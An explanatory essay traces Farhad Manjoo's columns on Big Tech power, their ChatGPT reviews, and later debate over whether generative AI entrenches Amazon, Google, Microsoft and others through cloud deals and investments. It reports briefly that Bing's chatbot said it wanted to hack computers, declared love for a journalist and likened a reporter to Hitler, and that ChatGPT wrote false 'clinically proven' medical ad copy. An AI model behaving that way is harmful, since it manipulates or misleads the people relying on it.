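# Farhad Manjoo on the generative AI race and tech-company power

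## Before ChatGPT: Manjoo on the power of the five largest technology companies, 2014 to 2022

Farhad Manjoo is an American journalist who uses the pronoun "they". They wrote a technology column for the online magazine Slate from 2008, moved to the Wall Street Journal in 2013, and took over the New York Times's technology column, State of the Art, in January 2014. From 2018 to 2023 they were an opinion columnist at the Times. They often wrote about the power of Amazon, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Google (now part of Alphabet) and Microsoft, which they called the Frightful Five. Their last year at the Times overlapped with the first year of ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, and the generative AI race that followed. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or other content after training on large amounts of existing material. Manjoo's earlier columns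 are relevant to that race because they offer a general explanation of why the largest technology companies stay dominant.

A *platform* is a product that other businesses must use to reach customers or to operate, such as an app store, a search engine or a cloud service, which rents out computing power and storage over the internet. An *incumbent* is a company that already dominates a market when a new technology or rival arrives. *Entrenchment* is the process by which its position grows stronger and rivals find it harder to displace. *Antitrust* law prohibits monopolies from abusing their position and bars mergers or agreements that reduce competition. In the United States, a company does not violate antitrust law just by being large.

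### The Frightful Five argument

In *Tech's 'Frightful 5' Will Dominate Digital Life for Foreseeable Future*, Manjoo (2016) coined the name "Frightful 5" for the five largest technology companies and argued that none of them was losing, though people in Silicon Valley liked to guess which one was. *The Great War, Part 2*, a later post from the American think tank R Street, placed the column near the start of the public turn against these companies.

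Manjoo began with the platforms each company owned. Microsoft controlled desktop computers and Google controlled web search. Apple and Google controlled the software on mobile phones, Facebook and Google controlled internet advertising, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google ran the clouds that many start-ups operated on. A customer could refuse one or two of these platforms but could hardly refuse them all. Many also had network effects, meaning that they became more useful as more people joined. For example, people chatted on WhatsApp because everyone they knew was already there.

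A strong platform helped its owner enter new markets. Apple was late to subscription music, yet its service drew 10 million subscribers in six months. Platforms also gave their owners information. Google could use what it learned from people's phones to build artificial intelligence that improved the phones, and Apple could see which apps were popular before deciding what to add to the iPhone. Geoffrey Parker, a business professor at Tulane University, told Manjoo that outside companies were in effect paying part of the giants' research and development costs.

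Manjoo thought that most successful start-ups strengthened the five largest technology companies, because the start-ups had to buy what the five sold. Most people in the industry assumed instead that a successful newcomer was a danger to the incumbents. Uber or Airbnb might well become giants, Manjoo wrote, but they would probably exist alongside the five rather than replace them.

The clearest case is Netflix, which by 2016 was on its way to dominating home entertainment but kept its films on Amazon's servers. As Manjoo explained to the radio host Terry Gross in Fresh Air's *How 5 Tech Giants Have Become More Like Governments Than Companies* (2017), Netflix was paying a competitor, since Amazon also makes television series. App makers had to sell through Apple's or Google's app store, which took 30 percent of those sales, and advertise on Facebook or Google to find customers. For example,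 if someone subscribes to a video service inside an iPhone app for $10 a month, Apple keeps $3 at that rate. The service pays Amazon for storage out of the remaining $7 and also has to recover the cost of the Google or Facebook ad that brought in the subscriber. If the service doubles its audience, both it and the companies it pays do better.

Snap, the maker of the messaging app Snapchat, had a harder time. It refused Facebook's $3 billion offer to buy it. Facebook later copied Stories, Snapchat's format for a slideshow that disappears after a day, and Instagram, which Facebook owned, soon had far more Stories users than Snapchat. Manjoo told Fresh Air that about half of Snapchat's revenue was going to Google for hosting, while Snap competed with Google and Facebook for advertisers. Manjoo concluded that the five largest companies now set "kind of a ceiling" on how successful a new company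 could be.

If start-ups could not bring down a giant, the serious challengers were the other giants. The advertising agency Ogilvy quotes Manjoo writing in January 2017 that the battles over cloud services, artificial intelligence, self-driving cars and almost everything else new "are being waged among the Five". In a later 2017 column, which Ricochet's *What's the Upside of America Being Home to the Tech Giants?* quotes at length, Manjoo wrote that each company feared both start-ups and the other four, so none felt able to slow down. This rivalry could also weaken government action. Manjoo had noted in 2016 that Amazon was the winner when the Justice Department accused Apple of conspiring to raise e-book prices.

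Ordinary households, including Manjoo's own, depended on these companies. In *Technology's frightful five*, Manjoo reported that nearly a tenth of their family's purchases in 2016 had gone through Amazon, and imagined a ruler who forced them to give up the five companies one at a time. Manjoo would give up Facebook first, then Microsoft and Apple, leaving Google and Amazon for last because life without them was so hard to picture. One household's ranking proves little about markets, but it explains why Manjoo doubted that customers would discipline these companies by leaving.

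### Two objections from 2017

The most detailed objection came from Project DISCO's *Manjoo*, a post on a blog with technology-industry backing. It cited Manjoo's description of the giants as nimble and paranoid about newcomers, and asked why anyone should hold that against them. It argued that Instagram's users got Stories because Snapchat had threatened to win them away. Renting Google's servers had also helped Snap, which told investors that building its own would have required a great deal of money up front. On takeovers, the post said that many founders want a larger company to buy them, and that Instagram and WhatsApp had no sustainable source of revenue when they started. On this reading, Manjoo left the giants no acceptable way to deal with a start-up, because he objected to their competing with it, selling to it or buying it.

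Users did gain from a second source of Stories, and a small company without a data center is better off renting one than going without. But the benefit to Snap does not refute Manjoo's point, because Google profited from Snap's growth even if its servers could make that growth cheaper. The two sides disagreed about what counts as harm. The Snap story shows little harm if only prices and quality for current customers count, but people who also care whether an independent rival can survive will give more weight to how the large companies treated smaller ones. Ricochet's *Will Apple, Google, Facebook, and Amazon Be Forever Dominant?* reproduces a passage from Wired in which Erin Griffith described this conduct. Facebook made at least ten attempts to copy Snap's most distinctive features, and Amazon started a price war with the retailer Diapers.com and then bought the weakened company.

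Benedict Evans, an analyst at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, doubted the forecast, and his objection seems the stronger one. He wrote in a post that Ricochet also quotes that dominant companies do not last, because they lose the market or the market stops mattering. Nokia had close to half of the mobile handset business and lost all of it. IBM still had the market for mainframe computers, but that market no longer mattered. Evans admitted that "something will change, but we don't know what" is impossible to falsify, and added that the same is true of "nothing will change". His argument requires only that a new technology make Google's position in search or Amazon's in retail less valuable, not that a start-up beat either company in its own market.

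Manjoo had anticipated this. They conceded in 2016 that IBM, Cisco, Intel and Oracle had once looked unbeatable. In *How the Frightful Five Put Start-Ups in a Lose-Lose Situation*, published on October 18, 2017, they discussed the theory that success makes a company vulnerable, recalled the fall of IBM and of Microsoft in its monopoly years, and answered, "Well, maybe not this time." Their reason, as quoted by Project DISCO, was that today's giants were "nimbler and more paranoid about upstart competition". That is a reason to expect them to spot a threat early, but Evans notes in his post that Microsoft had been working on mobile devices twenty years before and still lost the phone market.

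### What Manjoo wanted from government

In 2017 Manjoo was more certain that the technology giants had too much power than about what to do with them. Manjoo's October 25 column in The New York Times, *Can Washington Stop Big Tech Companies?*, opens by saying that the companies are too big and still growing, then continues, "We can stop them. But in all likelihood, we won't." Americans had previously turned to government to make cars safer and to break up a telephone monopoly. Yet presidents of both parties had mostly left the technology giants alone for nearly two decades, according to the longer extract in the Benton Institute's *Can Washington Stop Big Tech Companies?*

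Antitrust law was part of the difficulty. Manjoo told Fresh Air that American officials had been much stricter about corporate size until the 1980s, when a group of economists and lawyers known as the Chicago School, together with the Reagan administration, persuaded regulators to judge mergers and monopolies mainly by their effect on prices. Amazon passed that test easily. It kept prices low and reinvested what it earned, and in 2017 it had only about 8 percent of American retail sales and was a quarter of Walmart's size. Under the older approach, regulators would also have considered suppliers, neighboring industries and the warehouses and delivery networks that might let Amazon dominate later. Manjoo presented this chiefly as the argument of people who wanted to rewrite antitrust law, and they did not propose a particular remedy (what a court orders a company to do, or stop doing, after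 finding that it broke the law).

Manjoo was more definite about public investment and internet access. In *Google, not the state, is building the future*, Manjoo (2017) warned that corporations would decide how to deploy artificial intelligence unless the government spent far more on research into it. According to the extracts in *Why Tech Companies, Not Governments, Are Building the Future* (Low, 2017), leading technology companies were spending about $60 billion a year on research and development, compared with the $67 billion the federal government had spent on all non-defense research in 2015. That November, in *The Internet Is Dying. Repealing Net Neutrality Hastens That Death*, Manjoo (2017) defended the rules that stopped internet providers from selling faster delivery to websites that could pay for it. Repeal would have added to the incumbents' advantages, because they could afford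 faster delivery and most start-ups could not.

By the time Manjoo moved to the opinion pages, scandal and a falling share price had not changed their view of how powerful the companies were. In *Stumbles?* (2018) they pointed out that Facebook had just lost $120 billion of market value in one day and was still the fifth most valuable corporation on the American markets. But they had become more willing to name policies. In *But what should we actually do about Facebook?*, Manjoo (2021) weighed the options after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked the company's internal documents. They argued that a breakup would undo the mistake of letting Facebook buy its rivals and immediately reduce the power of its founder, Mark Zuckerberg. But it would leave several networks holding the same mass of personal data, and antitrust law had become so friendly to corporations that a federal judge had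 thrown out the government's cases that June. Manjoo favored strong privacy rules and laws forcing the company to open its data to researchers.

Manjoo opposed rules about what people may say online, partly on free-speech grounds and partly because such rules could give more power to the companies they were meant to restrain. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and members of both parties wanted to make that protection conditional. In *Facebook is bad. Fixing it rashly could make it much worse* (The New York Times, 2021), Manjoo argued that only the giants might have the money to operate under a flood of lawsuits, and noted that Facebook welcomed changes to the law while smaller sites such as Etsy were nervous. Manjoo preferred an investigative commission with the power to compel disclosure. Four years earlier,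 they had told Fresh Air that making Facebook check facts could turn it into something like a ministry of information.

Manjoo's forecast hardly changed. They wrote *The Rise of Big Tech May Just Be Starting* (2022) after technology shares had fallen, and emphasized how much the companies had still grown. Amazon took in $31 billion from advertising in 2021, less than a tenth of its revenue, while Snap, whose main business is advertising, took in $4 billion. Manjoo thought the chance for new anti-monopoly policy might be shrinking. They began to doubt the forecast as the economy weakened, but renewed it that summer in *Recession?*, citing 40 percent growth in Microsoft's cloud business and 33 percent in Amazon's.

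That same summer, in "I Was Wrong About Facebook", which Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted, Manjoo took back a 2009 Slate article that had scolded readers for staying off the site. Manjoo wrote that they had been carried away by a new technology and had trusted the people who built it. They now thought it was in no way good for society for a handful of companies to control so much of the internet, and they blamed the Obama administration for letting Facebook buy Instagram and WhatsApp. They regretted not criticizing those mergers until years later. This judgment is firmer than any in the 2017 columns, where Manjoo had often left others to make the case for intervention.

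### An early look at OpenAI

In July 2020, Manjoo wrote about OpenAI in a column titled "How Do You Know a Human Wrote This?", which Gulf News reprinted as *Artificial intelligence*. The column was about GPT-3, a large language model, which is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict words. Such programs later became the basis of ChatGPT. OpenAI had given a few hundred software developers access to GPT-3. One was building a service that turned a few bullet points into a polite email, and another was creating characters for text-based adventure games. Manjoo found the software "amazing, spooky, humbling and more than a little terrifying", and half-seriously expected it to take their job.

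Manjoo's concerns about GPT-3 were misinformation, spam, bias and the difficulty of telling a person's writing from a machine's. OpenAI was vetting each application and required developers to disclose that a bot had written the text, precautions that Manjoo thought "may be enough for now". Manjoo did not discuss competition or ask which companies would profit. In 2017 they had described the contest over artificial intelligence as one among the five giants, but GPT-3, the most powerful language model of 2020, came from OpenAI, which was not one of the five.

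## The ChatGPT columns: how Manjoo judged OpenAI and its rivals, December 2022 to late 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and within about three weeks Google's management had declared a "code red", according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Is a Code Red for Google's Search Business*. Google accounted for 93 percent of search-driven traffic, and a chatbot could answer many of the questions people typed into Google. Microsoft, an early investor in OpenAI, put in another $10 billion. On February 7, 2023, it showed a new version of its Bing search engine, with AI-written summaries beside the results and a chatbot that used OpenAI's models, as The Economist's *Is Google's 20-year dominance of search in peril?* recounts. Google presented its own chatbot, Bard, the same week. An astronomer noticed that Bard had misstated the achievements of the James Webb Space Telescope,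 and Google then quickly lost roughly 8 percent of its market value, according to *Google and Microsoft Both Announce AI-Powered Search*. A reporter at the Bing launch wrote in Platformer's *Microsoft kickstarts the AI arms race* that Microsoft might have a once-in-a-generation chance to change consumers' habits, but doubted that moving first would matter, since Google had won the original competition in search after watching earlier companies make mistakes.

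Two of the Frightful Five were now competing with each other, as Manjoo had predicted, but a company outside the five had started the competition. Manjoo wrote three columns about generative AI during these months, all mainly about what the software could do for its users.

### The December 2022 column

In *ChatGPT Has a Devastating Sense of Humor*, Manjoo (2022) reviewed the chatbot soon after its release. The column ran in print on December 17 and also appeared in the Deccan Herald. ChatGPT was the first computer Manjoo had found fun to talk to. They asked it about the Federal Reserve, the nature of consciousness and whether a hot dog is a sandwich. They were reluctant to praise or condemn it strongly, because its potential for harm and good was "at least for now, quite limited". People could use it to spread misinformation, and students could cheat on essays with it, but OpenAI seemed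 to be "doing what you'd want" from a company releasing a powerful technology.

Manjoo based that approval on an interview with Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. She said the company was watching how people used and misused ChatGPT, quickly changing it to address evident harms, and improving it in response to feedback.

Manjoo described two problems that OpenAI was trying to solve, alignment and hallucination. They defined alignment as an AI's ability to carry out its creators' goals, "in other words, to resist causing harm in the world". Hallucination is the tendency of AI systems to make things up when they get confused. OpenAI tackled both with reinforcement learning from human feedback, hiring people to talk to the model and rate its responses. The model learned from the ratings which kinds of response were good. For example, if raters give high marks to answers that correct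 a false premise, the model learns to correct false premises more often. Manjoo's definition of alignment treats the creators' goals and the public's safety as the same thing, but the two can differ when a company's goal is to release a product before its competitor does.

The training withstood some of Manjoo's attempts to defeat it. ChatGPT denied that vaccines cause autism, and denied it again when Manjoo cited an uncle. When asked for a poem on the theme, it wrote one that described the claim as a myth. But when Manjoo then asked for advertising copy for a toilet plunger that could also make long-distance calls and cure hepatitis C, ChatGPT wrote that the plunger was "clinically proven" to cure the disease.

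ChatGPT also failed a problem about the Great Lakes. Manjoo asked how much water someone would have to drain from the largest lake to make its volume equal to that of the smallest. ChatGPT gave Lake Superior's volume as 2,902 cubic miles and Lake Ontario's as 393, so by its own figures the answer was 2,509 cubic miles. (It should have used Lake Erie, which holds less water than Ontario, but Manjoo did not point this out.) ChatGPT instead answered that the task was impossible because Lake Superior was already at its "minimum volume", and it repeated the claim when Manjoo asked about using a pump. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a skeptic of the technique behind such models, told Manjoo that they were "still not reliable" and still did not understand the physical world. Manjoo thought Marcus clearly had a point.

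Manjoo nevertheless called modesty ChatGPT's best feature, but their own tests give reason to doubt this. ChatGPT hedged about whether wars can be just and whether abortion is murder, questions on which people's values differ, but it was wrong about the minimum volume of Lake Superior and did not hedge. Murati had said that the model "can tell you when it's wrong", but a user who relied on its hedging to decide which facts to check would have missed the lake error.

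In 2020 Manjoo had praised OpenAI for restricting access to GPT-3 and, according to Gulf News, for inviting outside researchers to study its biases. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public, partly, Murati said, to find and remove its misunderstandings. Manjoo approved of both approaches but did not explain why the looser one was now enough. One possible reason is that ChatGPT was trained with human feedback, while the GPT-3 of 2020 was not.

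### Self-correction under commercial pressure

In early 2023, competition left companies with less time and less will to correct their products as promised. Google had nearly the whole search market to protect, while Microsoft risked little because its share was so small, so both had a reason to show their chatbots early. In an essay, Digital Planet, a research program at Tufts University, accused the two companies of rushing out "half-baked products". Bing's chatbot said it wanted to hack computers and spread misinformation, declared its love for one New York Times journalist and compared another reporter to Hitler. Although Bing used models from OpenAI, Microsoft's partner, the weeks OpenAI had spent learning from ChatGPT's users did not prevent these failures.

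Still, outsiders found the faults quickly, which gives Manjoo some support. The fall in Google's value also suggests that a public mistake can be expensive, although investors may have been reacting to the new Bing as well as to Bard's error. But bad publicity mostly deters mistakes that are embarrassing enough to make the news. In *One year in*, the writer Vauhini Vara recalls asking ChatGPT about herself early in 2023. It gave her the wrong birthplace and credited her with two journalism awards she had not won. Errors like these do not affect a company's share price, and readers may have no reason to check them.

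Manjoo thought the potential for harm was limited, but in education that soon looked like an underestimate. New York City's schools chancellor banned ChatGPT in January 2023. The journalist Sue Halpern (2023) reported in the New Yorker that one of her students walked through a library during finals week in May and saw it open on just about every laptop. More than half of the young people surveyed by Junior Achievement, an education nonprofit, thought that using a chatbot for schoolwork was cheating, yet nearly half said they were likely to do it. This evidence shows that a tool with well-known faults can spread faster than institutions can decide what to do about it, though it doesn't measure how much learning anyone lost.

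Murati told Manjoo that the more feedback ChatGPT received, the better it would become. Users can therefore expect fewer errors, but smaller rivals are at a disadvantage because the company with the most users can collect the most corrections, improve its product and attract still more users. Manjoo had described a similar advantage in 2016, when they wrote about what Google learned from people's phones, but did not mention it here. The summary published with Vara's essay describes the public's role in this exchange, saying the companies "deftly used us to train up their creation". The advantage of having more users has limits, though. Google had far more users than OpenAI in 2022, and ChatGPT still caught it off guard.

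### ChatGPT as a writer's tool

By the spring of 2023, Manjoo was using ChatGPT routinely at work, as they described in the New York Times column *Already, ChatGPT Is Changing How I Do My Job* (2023), which ran in print on April 23. In the opening, excerpted in *Journalist Says 'ChatGPT Is Already Changing How I Do My Job'* (2023), Manjoo describes how a person starts with gimmicky prompts and ends up turning to the chatbot "for big tasks and small". It failed often, but Manjoo could imagine many people coming to depend on it. Only the iPhone, Google search and the internet had given Manjoo a similar sense of possibility.

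Manjoo compared ChatGPT to a jetpack, in a passage that Willison (2023), a software developer who writes about AI, posted on his blog. The jetpack was buggy and sometimes crashed, but it could shrink hours of work to minutes. Manjoo had first written that a working jetpack "screams", but disliked the verb, asked ChatGPT for alternatives and used its top suggestion, "soars". They also recommended ChatGPT for writing transitions between sections of an article, because even a bad suggestion could help a writer who was stuck.

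Nicholas Carlson, the global editor in chief of the news site Insider, told Manjoo how he used ChatGPT when prosecutors indicted Donald Trump. He pasted in the charging documents and asked for a 300-word summary, but he still wanted a reporter to read the whole indictment. Carlson had advised his staff to trust the chatbot as they would "a blabbermouth blowhard at a bar three drinks in", and Manjoo liked the advice. It makes users responsible for checking the chatbot's answers, whereas in the December column Manjoo had relied heavily on OpenAI's corrections.

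The harshest reply was Pro Rhetoric's *HackGPT, More Like* (2023), by a blogger who writes for speechwriters. The blogger argued that AI composition so far "only helps terrible writers" and mocked a Times columnist for needing software to get from "screams" to "soars". The blogger had yet to see one powerful example of ChatGPT helping a serious writer, but allowed that it might eventually help semi-competent ones and serve as a research assistant. A single verb is weak evidence that ChatGPT improves writing, but Manjoo's main claim was that it saved time and frustration. A programmer made a similar claim in Generic White's *Two-Player Word Processor*. He guessed that he had consulted his chatbot a hundred times in one working day, and thought the work would otherwise have taken twice as long.

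*ChatGPT Will Make Writers Lazy*, a law professor's reply in The Volokh Conspiracy, is more relevant to the power of technology companies. The professor had grown up with word processors and spell-check and had never learned to spell well or write neatly. He expected chatbots to have the same effect on harder skills, such as choosing words, linking ideas and digesting a document quickly. Each use, he wrote, would increase writers' "dependency on this technology". If he is right, writers will save time now but will need to keep buying help with work they once did alone. But a writer who depends on chatbots does not necessarily depend on OpenAI. Microsoft and Google already offered their own, and someone looking for a verb could switch between them in seconds.

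Manjoo also began using ChatGPT for some tasks they had once used Google for. In a later interview with Dixit, in *ChatGPT for Writers*, Manjoo said they used it to brainstorm before writing, to criticize early paragraphs and to finish half-formed analogies. Above all they used it to find words, in place of dictionaries, thesauruses and "wild-goose Google searches". This is one writer's experience, and Google probably doesn't earn much of its money from searches like these, but it is a small example of the kind of change that Benedict Evans had said could undo an incumbent.

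### Programming without code

The third column, *It's the End of Computer Programming as We Know It* (Manjoo, 2023), published on June 2, makes Manjoo's clearest claim about who would gain from AI. Manjoo recalled learning about programming as a small child from the manual for a Sinclair ZX Spectrum, a home computer, and had always thought it backward that people had to learn a machine's precise language. Now AI might turn programming from a "rarefied, highly compensated occupation" into a skill that people in many fields could pick up and use at work. Manjoo wrote that this would not necessarily be terrible for programmers and would be "great for the rest of us".

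The argument rests on the history of *abstraction*, in which programmers gradually moved further from the electronics. Early programmers worked in ones and zeros. Assembly language replaced these with short written commands, and languages such as C, Python and Java were even easier to read. On this account, ordinary English could be the last step, with a person describing what a program should do and a large language model writing the code.

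Most of Manjoo's evidence came from companies with something to sell. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had surveyed 2,000 programmers about its assistant, Copilot, and 88 percent said it made them more productive. Google's researchers found that AI cut "coding iteration time" among the company's programmers by 6 percent. The two studies covered different tools and measured different things, but the gap between their results is a reason not to treat the survey as a measure of time saved. Google's DeepMind had reported that its AlphaCode system performed about as well as a novice with up to a year of training. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, had just announced that "everyone is a programmer now". Manjoo noted that Matt Welsh, an AI entrepreneur who thought programming would become obsolete, might be serving his own interests, but did not say the same of Huang.

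Readers left more than 700 comments on the column. One commenter in a Slashdot discussion thread, *NYT* (2023), asked whether Manjoo was hedging, since the headline announced the end of programming while the text said the world would still need skilled programmers. The forecast about professionals has held up well. In March 2026 the journalist Clive Thompson published a New York Times Magazine article with nearly the same title, after interviewing more than 70 software developers. He concluded that many Silicon Valley programmers were "now barely programming", according to Slashdot's *Will AI Bring 'the End of Computer Programming As We Know It'?*. Willison, whom Thompson interviewed, called the article accurate in *Coding After Coders* (2026). Interviews with professional developers don't show whether Manjoo's other prediction was right, that people without training would program as part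 of ordinary jobs.

Even if that prediction comes true, the companies that own the tools may gain as much as the people who use them. The Spectrum that Manjoo's father brought home came with the BASIC programming language, and its maker could not later withdraw the language or raise the price of writing a program. Codex and Copilot run on their owners' computers, so the owners can change the price or the terms at any time. More people can learn to make software, but all of them will rely on a few suppliers. Manjoo described the same arrangement in 2016, when start-ups were flourishing while paying Amazon and Apple, but did not discuss it in the June column.

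### Licensing, antitrust and Manjoo's departure

By the time the June column appeared, AI executives were asking for regulation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate Judiciary Committee on May 16 that the country needed a new agency to license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities", as Wheeler (2023) reported. In the three columns, Manjoo doesn't develop a position on Altman's proposal, AI regulation in general, the contest between Bing and Bard, or the government's antitrust case over Google search, which went to trial that September. On November 22, 2023, *NY Times columnist Manjoo announces departure* (Ahmed, 2023) reported that Manjoo was leaving the Times.

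## After the columns: who gained from generative AI, 2024 to 2026

Manjoo returned to Slate in April 2024 with r/Farhad, an occasional column about interesting things they had read on the discussion site Reddit. It ended that year. In April 2025 they explained how they use ChatGPT in an interview with Claire Vo, host of the podcast How I AI. Lenny's Newsletter's *How this former NYT columnist uses ChatGPT to brainstorm ideas, do research* lists a segment on Manjoo's journey "from skepticism to adoption", but their columns of 2022 and 2023 were already enthusiastic. By 2025 they were using the chatbot more. According to Vo (2025), in *Farhad Manjoo's AI-Powered Writing Workflow for Research, Wordcraft, and Editing*, they had gone from consulting it occasionally for reference to keeping it open in a second window while working on nearly every draft.

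Manjoo now also used ChatGPT for research, because it could search the web and link to what it found. In a demonstration, they asked it for commentary on President Trump's tariffs, especially any in favor, and got names, arguments and links to outlets such as Reuters. They then narrowed the question to the car industry. Manjoo treated such answers as leads and checked the linked pages. They did not rely on ChatGPT to find deep flaws in logic or to write their articles.

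Vo reports nothing from Manjoo about the power of AI companies, regulation or antitrust, so the interview gives no sign that Manjoo's views on them had changed. But with the tariff question, one writer did use a company outside the Frightful Five for a task that suits a search engine. Other writers have debated whether such choices will weaken the largest technology companies or those companies will profit from AI anyway.

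### How AI could strengthen the incumbents

Computing power is the most obvious advantage. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, noted in 2024 that Nvidia made most of the chips needed to develop AI, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated cloud computing (*Eric Posner forsees a concentration of economic and corporate political power*). He expected AI to reinforce these companies' dominance. Developers need their computers to train a model and then for inference, which means answering users' requests, so they keep paying after the model is finished. By February 2026 the four biggest platform companies had announced $650 billion of AI investment, according to the analyst Benedict Evans (2026), which few newcomers could match.

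Data can add to the advantage, since a company with more users can learn more from them. According to an essay from the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2025), AI is strengthening this effect, though a newcomer that attracts enough users can also benefit.

Incumbents can also put AI into products that people already use. The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle warned in 2023 that large companies were quickly bundling language models with their existing services (*Diane Coyle identifies policies to ensure that AI technology generates productivity*). She doubted that open-source models, which anyone can download and run, would do much to stop them. Google, for example, began placing AI-written summaries at the top of its search page in 2024 and later added a chatbot-style search called AI Mode (WNYC, *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*). People who search on Google now get the company's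 AI without having to choose it.

The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the technology industry, argues in its 2025 report *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* that distribution matters more when models become hard to tell apart. The report points to the day in January 2025 when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek alarmed investors with a model that seemed comparable to OpenAI's and far cheaper to build. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17 percent, but those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. The reaction makes sense if cheaper models help companies that already have customers, though one day of trading proves little about who will win.

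Evans, who had doubted in 2017 that the giants would stay dominant, wrote in Benedict's Newsletter (2026) that OpenAI has no unique technology and no network effect, that its many users are not very engaged, and that the incumbents have matched what it can do. Advertising gives Google and Meta another advantage. DeLong, in *Rashomon-AI*, quotes the analyst Ben Thompson's view that their advertising is the most compelling consumer use of AI, and that most people don't want to pay for AI themselves. If Thompson is right, a company with an advertising business can earn money from AI through ads, while a chatbot maker has to persuade people to pay.

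### Investment in start-ups

The large companies also finance many of their possible rivals. They supplied 33 percent of the capital that AI firms raised in 2023 and nearly 67 percent of the capital that generative AI firms raised, according to Gambacorta and Shreeti, in *Big techs' AI empire*. Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, compiled the investments of 13 large technology companies between July 2019 and December 2025. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, gives these figures for the companies that Manjoo had called the Frightful Five:

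| Company | AI firms it invested in | Model developers among them | AI firms it acquired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 136 | Anthropic, AI21 | 3 |
| Amazon | 46 | Anthropic | 4 |
| Microsoft | 25 | Adept AI, G42, Inflection, Mistral, OpenAI | 3 |
| Meta | 8 | none | 11 |
| Apple | 0 | none | 13 |

(Elsewhere, Barnett puts Microsoft's total at about 96 firms.) Posner argues that Microsoft and OpenAI had an opportunity to collude because Microsoft was both OpenAI's largest investor and its competitor. Barnett sees such investments as a sensible division of labor, since start-ups know how to build models and large companies have money and data centers. He also argues that OpenAI might never have entered the market without Microsoft, because venture capital firms might not have accepted so large and risky an investment.

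Barnett adds that Microsoft had no voting rights at OpenAI. It held a non-voting observer's seat on the board from November 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. Barnett's point does not fully answer Posner, who was describing a less formal kind of influence that doesn't require a vote. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft expressed misgivings and could offer jobs to OpenAI's whole staff. Employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took Altman back.

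But Posner's statement that Microsoft had "a lock on ChatGPT" did not hold up. OpenAI agreed in June 2024 to supply its chatbot to Apple. In January 2025 Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and kept only a right of first refusal (the right to be offered the work before anyone else), which it gave up that October. OpenAI has also sold its most advanced models for businesses for well below the price of competing Microsoft products, according to a press report that Barnett cites.

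### Why the incumbents might lose anyway

Barnett argues, as Evans did in 2017, that leadership in digital markets tends to last for a while and then collapse. Cisco, for example, was the most valuable company in the world in March 2000, but few people now count it among the technology giants. Evans returned to the point in May 2026 with a chart of how smartphones eroded Microsoft's share of all computers sold.

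Barnett expects open-source models to speed up such changes, because free models put pressure on the prices of paid ones and give new companies something to build on. DeepSeek used elements of Meta's and Alibaba's open models. Barnett compares this with Android, the phone software that Google gave to manufacturers. Nokia's Symbian software fell from 37 percent of the market in early 2009 to 4 percent five years later. The example shows that a free product can destroy a leader's position, but Google was the company that benefited. Barnett also cites Google's office software, which took customers from Microsoft, another giant. These cases are consistent with Manjoo's 2017 argument that the giants' serious challengers were the other giants.

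OpenAI is better evidence for Barnett because it was a newcomer. Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, but OpenAI used it to overtake Google. According to Barnett, ChatGPT had 75 percent of the American chatbot market in December 2025, compared with 9.4 percent for Microsoft's Copilot, 7.4 percent for the start-up Perplexity and almost 6 percent for Google's Gemini.

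Google looks much stronger when measured by users. In October 2025 Altman said that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, and Alphabet said that the Gemini app had more than 650 million monthly users. Weekly users also count as monthly users, so OpenAI was still ahead, but within three years of ChatGPT's launch Google had become a serious rival to the start-up.

High costs limit how many other companies can compete. DeepSeek reportedly built its chatbot for a few million dollars, but Barnett cites industry research that puts its full development and infrastructure costs at about $500 million. That is far less than the largest companies spend but far more than most start-ups can raise. In Barnett's list of suppliers, the number of competitors grows from chips and cloud services to the apps that people use. Many writing assistants or image generators may compete with one another while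 all buying computing power from a few companies.

### Who gets paid when a start-up wins

The AI Now Institute claims that the owners of the cloud profit whichever developer succeeds, since every chatbot answer uses computing power that someone has to pay for. Netflix and Snap were also customers of the cloud companies when Manjoo wrote about them. In AI, the cloud companies often own part of their customers too. Google agreed in January 2025 to invest another $1 billion in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, two months after Amazon announced it would invest another $4 billion.

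Some of this money comes back to the investor. AI Now, citing a January 2025 Federal Trade Commission staff report on AI partnerships, describes "circular spending agreements" that help cloud companies recover what they invest. A cloud company invests in a developer, which spends part of the money on that company's services. The cloud company has to supply the computing, so its gain from the payment is only the profit on the sale. But it also gets a large customer and keeps its stake in the developer.

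AI Now reports that Microsoft receives 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue, while Barnett describes the payment as 20 percent of profits. The difference is large for a company that is losing money. If OpenAI took in $10 billion and spent $12 billion, Microsoft would receive $2 billion under a revenue share and nothing under a profit share.

The October 2025 agreement ended Microsoft's right of first refusal, so OpenAI could buy cloud services from others without offering Microsoft the business first. Barnett takes this change as evidence of OpenAI's independence. Microsoft also gained from the agreement. According to the companies' announcement, it received a stake of about 27 percent in the restructured OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. OpenAI had already signed a cloud deal in June 2025 with Google, its main rival in answering people's questions.

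Anthropic has signed similar contracts. In October 2025 it announced a deal with Google, worth tens of billions of dollars, to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. The next month it committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, while Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. These contracts support AI Now's claim about the cloud owners, because Google and Microsoft earn money from Claude even when it takes users from their own chatbots. Nvidia also gains, because the computing Anthropic buys from Microsoft runs on Nvidia's chips.

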